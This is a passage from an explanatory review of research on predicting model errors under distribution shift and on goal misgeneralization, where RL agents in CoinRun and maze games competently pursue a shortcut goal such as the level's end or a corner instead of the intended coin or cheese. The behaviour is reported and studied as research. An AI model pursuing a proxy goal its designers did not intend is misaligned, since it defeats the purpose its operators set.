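
### Two ways to predict errors

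*Counterfactual simulation* checks whether the variable in a new prompt still works as it did in familiar ones. The researcher copies the subspace from the new prompt into k familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. The score is the fraction of these prompts in which the model then gives the expected answer. Suppose the new prompt is the one about Mary and John, and its position value should be "first". A familiar prompt says that Anna and Tom were in the park and that Anna gave a pen to someone, so the model normally answers "Tom". After the copy it should answer "Anna", the first name. If the model gives the expected answer in nine out of ten familiar prompts, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the position properly for the new prompt, and that its answer is probably wrong.

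*Value probing* takes less compute. The researcher trains a linear probe on correctly answered familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the subspace. The score for a new prompt is the probability of the probe's most likely value. If the probe gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the method predicts a correct answer. If it gives 0.55, the representation is close to the boundary between the two values, and an error is more likely. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be rare and expensive to collect.

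Huang and colleagues compared these with two older approaches. One uses the model's *confidence*, the probability it gives to the words of its own answer. The other, *correctness probing*, trains a linear probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, usually using the representation of the last token in the prompt.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Besides the task with names, the model judged whether a price lay between two bounds, named the country of a city, and answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the fifth task, it had instructions not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books. For each task, Huang and colleagues tested two shifts that left the right answer unchanged but lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Their poster shows an algebra question that the model answers correctly when the options are labeled A, B,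 C and D, but incorrectly when they are labeled "Alpha", "Bravo", "Charlie" and "Delta".

Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The scores are again AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The two middle columns report scores for the same kind of correctness probe applied at different places in the model.

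| Task and shift | Confidence | Correctness probe, last token | Correctness probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Prices: typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Names: reworded prompt | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.665 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
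| Cities: another language | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: other examples | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: words as labels | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| MMLU: misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
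| Average | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improves the average by 13.84% over earlier methods. That is close to the 0.139 gap between its average and that of confidence, the older method with the highest average. Counterfactual simulation beat every older method on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were MMLU with words as labels and the longer Harry Potter passages, where a version of confidence that uses only the words of the answer scored 0.931.

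Different older methods do well on different shifts. An engineer who knew in advance which one to choose for each shift would average about 0.80, reducing the advantage of counterfactual simulation to about 0.06. The main benefit of counterfactual simulation is therefore consistency. On prompts of the familiar type, it averaged 0.904, only slightly above the last-token probe's 0.883, but the probe fell to 0.714 after the shift. Value probing, the other new method, was only slightly better than confidence after the shift.

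The advantage of confidence or simulation can also depend on the size of the shift. In the cities task, Huang and colleagues put two worked examples from the same country in the prompt. When the country was Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely changed, and confidence scored 0.90 and simulation 0.93. When it was Suriname, accuracy fell much further and confidence dropped to 0.69, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

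### What the causal role contributes

Counterfactual simulation differs from the older methods in more than its choice of feature, so its success does not show that the feature's causal role is responsible. The two correctness probes are a fairer comparison because they differ only in location. For MMLU and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last token, and the results are nearly identical. In the other three tasks, where the locations differ, the probe on the causal variable averaged 0.81 after the shifts, compared with 0.70 for the probe on the last token. On familiar prompts, they had scored 0.92 and 0.89. Many places in the model carried information that predicted errors on familiar prompts, but the information at the causal variable predicted errors better after the shifts.

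Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably indicate how it will behave, but their results are less absolute. Probes on parts of the representation outside the causal variable still averaged 0.68 after the shifts and reached 0.84 in the cities task with other examples.

A causal role is not enough either. Subspaces that performed better in the swapping test usually predicted errors better, but this relationship did not hold among the best-performing subspaces. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it answers correctly. A variable that is always right cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

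### Whether the two results conflict

The experiments make different kinds of prediction and compare different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they predict | The rule a network will follow on a new kind of input | Whether one particular answer is right |
| What they compare | Many networks | Many inputs to one network |
| What they need from the new environment | Nothing | The input, and usually the model's answer to it |
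| What they need in advance | Similar networks whose later behaviour is known | A known mechanism, and prompts that the model answers correctly |

A by-product of training can be a good predictor across networks because the same training run produced both it and the rule the network learned. If learning to nest usually creates sign-matching heads, their presence indicates that a network learned to nest, even if it doesn't use them to compute its answers. Within one network, the heads are the same for every input, so predicting which answers are correct requires a feature that varies with the input. A feature the network doesn't use to compute the answer may correlate with correctness in familiar conditions, but that correlation may not hold after a shift. An error in a variable the network does use is more likely to affect the answer.

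The findings are therefore compatible, but Huang and colleagues' general conclusion is too strong if it covers comparisons between networks. Li and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because they removed attention patterns and did not swap the value of a specific variable. Their networks may contain causal variables that would have predicted the rule better than the heads did.

The first approach suits forecasting before deployment because it needs no shifted inputs, but it depends on having a population of trained networks. Li and colleagues could train 270 networks because the largest had only about 153,000 parameters, and they could identify the useful heads because they already knew both rules. They expect single heads to matter less in larger models. Their marker was also less accurate for unfamiliar training settings, and a large deployed model is likely to differ from any smaller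 models trained for comparison.

The second approach, counterfactual simulation, works on a model of realistic size, but it is closer to a monitor than to a marker because it is applied to answers given after the shift has begun. Evaluating each answer requires running the model many times. The approach also depends on knowing the mechanism. On MMLU, where researchers understand how the model selects an option but not how it solves problems in law or algebra, counterfactual simulation was slightly worse than confidence on familiar questions.

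Misgeneralization may be especially hard for this method to detect. Huang and colleagues let the variable's expected value come from either the prompt or the model's own answer. Anyone who can work out the position from the prompt already knows the right name and does not need a prediction. If the expected value comes from the model's answer, the method checks only whether the variable and the answer agree. Suppose the model wrongly encodes "second" for the sentence about Mary and John and answers "John". Copying "second" into familiar prompts will reliably produce the second name, so the wrong answer will receive a high score. The method can detect a broken mechanism, but it may not distinguish a model that competently follows the wrong rule from one that follows the right rule.

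## CoinRun and mazes: agents that pursue the wrong goal

Some of the clearest cases of a network competently following the wrong rule come from video games. Researchers train game-playing agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall. The coin's position is the core variable, and the end of the level is the shortcut.

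In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin and often missed it.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000, made the failure much rarer, and doing it in more levels made it rarer still. Even the 2% setting had far more exceptions than Waterbirds, which has 240.

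Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They averaged their results over ten training runs with different random seeds. Their agents also ran past the coin. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agents learned to collect it anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such cases with two numbers. The first, α, is the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the shortcut require different behavior, and the second, β, is the share of such levels after deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

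### Has the agent lost the coin?

An agent that runs past the coin may have discarded the coin's position, or it may represent the position but not use it to steer. Making the coin invisible is one way to test whether it affects the agent's route. Shah and colleagues' original agents earned almost the same reward with an invisible coin as with a visible one, so they were probably collecting it by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small effect on their route.

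In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels. A policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping or stepping down to the right collected it in 55.5%. They suggest that the trained agent did better because it avoided hazards. Making the coin invisible gives a cleaner comparison, because the agent's skill stays the same.

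Langosco and colleagues also examined the network's two outputs. The *actor* chooses the next action, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have expected it to stop there, but it kept running to the right all 114 times it reached the wall.

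### Features that respond to coins

In an earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues found a coin detector inside a CoinRun agent. They used *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers an output, and found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies in the third of five convolutional layers. The network once misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%.

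To check the hazard features, the researchers edited the network's weights to make it blind to one kind of hazard at a time. They tested each version on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Levels lost to buzzsaws | Levels lost to left-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% |

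The edits were precise but incomplete. Blinding the network to buzzsaws had about 39% of the effect of making them invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Hilton and colleagues did not report a similar edit for the coin. Such an edit might have changed little on ordinary levels, because an agent that only runs right reaches the coin anyway.

When other researchers moved the coin, this network ran past it too, so finding a coin feature on ordinary levels did not show that the agent would follow the coin. The moved coin also generally stopped raising the critic's estimate, although a slightly different version of the game may have contributed to this. The feature might respond mainly to a coin beside a wall, because every coin in training was beside one.

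In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

These findings come from different networks and do not settle the question. A more direct test would freeze the weights of an agent that ignores the coin, show it coins in random places, and train probes to read their positions from each layer, with an untrained network as the baseline. The coin is visible in the input, so early layers probably preserve some information about its position, and the test would show at which layer the probes can no longer read it. Training with the coin placed randomly in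 2% of levels cannot settle this, because it changes the whole network.

### A maze agent that tracks the cheese

The evidence is clearer for a maze agent rewarded for reaching cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right corner during training, and the agent still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a larger top-right region. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

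In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of a 25 × 25 grid. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the others, it usually headed for the corner.

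Three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even when the number of steps was the same, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to attract the agent. Predicting the agent's choices this way required results from other shifted mazes.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 channels were active at the cheese's position. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze, which is a form of interchange intervention. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the fork 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time if it was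 in the same place.

A broader test gave weaker results. Over every open square in 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore also affect the agent through something other than the cheese's position.

When Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often went to the matching place in the maze. On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average probability of each step towards the chosen square was 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

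This agent had kept and used the core variable, but the corner still influenced its route, much as the background influenced the Waterbirds networks. Finding the cheese channels would have shown that the agent could pursue cheese outside the corner, but not how often it would fail to reach the cheese.

### Agents that differ only by seed

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It seemed to have learned the target's colour rather than its shape.

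Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a more specific explanation. A network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
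| Yellow line (training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red channel or the green one, and can do equally well in training with either. An agent that uses only green cannot see the red line and goes to the yellow gem. If it uses only red, it can see both the red line and the gem, and may choose by shape.

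Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds, changing only the random seed. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. The strength of an agent's preference for the green line over the red one explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The colour channel therefore accounts for much of the apparent preference for colour, but not all of it. One agent favoured the green line over the red line but the red line over the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

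Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line both moved competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

A useful marker must therefore distinguish networks that look identical in training, as with the bracket-string models. If half the agents go one way and half the other, a forecast based only on the architecture, training procedure and training score will be right half the time. Rare goals are even harder to detect. If only one agent in 512 is a real exception and a marker wrongly flags 1% of normal agents, it will raise about five false alarms.

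An engineer would also have to measure the right variable. Probes for colour and shape might not reveal whether an agent relies on the red or the green channel. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that misgeneralization can occur when training fits more than one goal. Shah and colleagues note that their account cannot predict which goal an agent will learn.

### Forecasting goals from training history

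In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) predicted agents' goals from their training histories rather than their internals. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different targets. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

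Their model assigns a value to each colour and shape, and adds the two to get the value of an object. Training raises the target's value to a fixed level, and features that the network learns faster receive more of the increase. Suppose the fixed level is 5 and shape receives four times as much of the increase as colour. An agent trained on a red cross ends up with 4 for crosses and 1 for red. If it then trains on a red ring, red already supplies 1 of the 5, so training adds 3.2 for rings and 0.8 for red. A blue cross is now worth 4 and a blue ring 3.2. The model predicts that an agent that reaches one of these two objects will reach the cross about 69% of the time, even though the latest training rewarded only the ring.

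Real agents also kept some of their earlier goals. Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters shared by all the agents and tested it on training histories left out of the fit. It predicted these better than a version based only on the last stage of training. A version that didn't include the order of the stages predicted them nearly as well as the full model, so order explained only a small part of the differences between agents.

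In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each history. Their model gives the same forecast for all agents with the same history, so it cannot identify those that differ because of their seed.

### Reading the goal before the shift

Other researchers have read goals and plans from agents' internals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes on a language model moving through a grid recovered between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the grid's size. The probes often marked neighbouring squares too, so the model encoded the goal's position only roughly. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that linear probes could read an agent's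 current subgoal from a frozen transformer, although the training data never stated the subgoals.

Similar work studies agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to read an agent's planned moves on ordinary levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also edited the activations that encode a plan and measured how often the agent's moves changed to match the edited plan. These experiments examine what an agent is doing in its current task and do not predict which of two goals it will follow when the goals require different actions.

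The closest thing to such a forecast comes from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which describes an agent controlled by a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve only that layout. The agent then got stuck when the goal and lava were placed elsewhere, which confirmed the problem. This is a single example, and getting stuck is less clearly misgeneralization than running competently past a coin. A missing variable is also much easier to find in a decision tree, because a variable that no test uses cannot affect the action.

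No published study appears to have measured which variables a neural-network agent discarded, used them to predict its goal, and tested the prediction under distribution shift. Langosco and colleagues' 15 maze agents, trained with cheese regions from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares, would be a good place to try. Mini and colleagues found that the two agents with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, but the researchers looked for cheese channels mainly in the 5 × 5 agent.

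The cheese moved during training in every region larger than one square, so an engineer could probe for its position using only familiar mazes, then record a forecast for each agent before moving the cheese elsewhere. The experiment would need several seeds for each region size, because region size already predicts much of the result.
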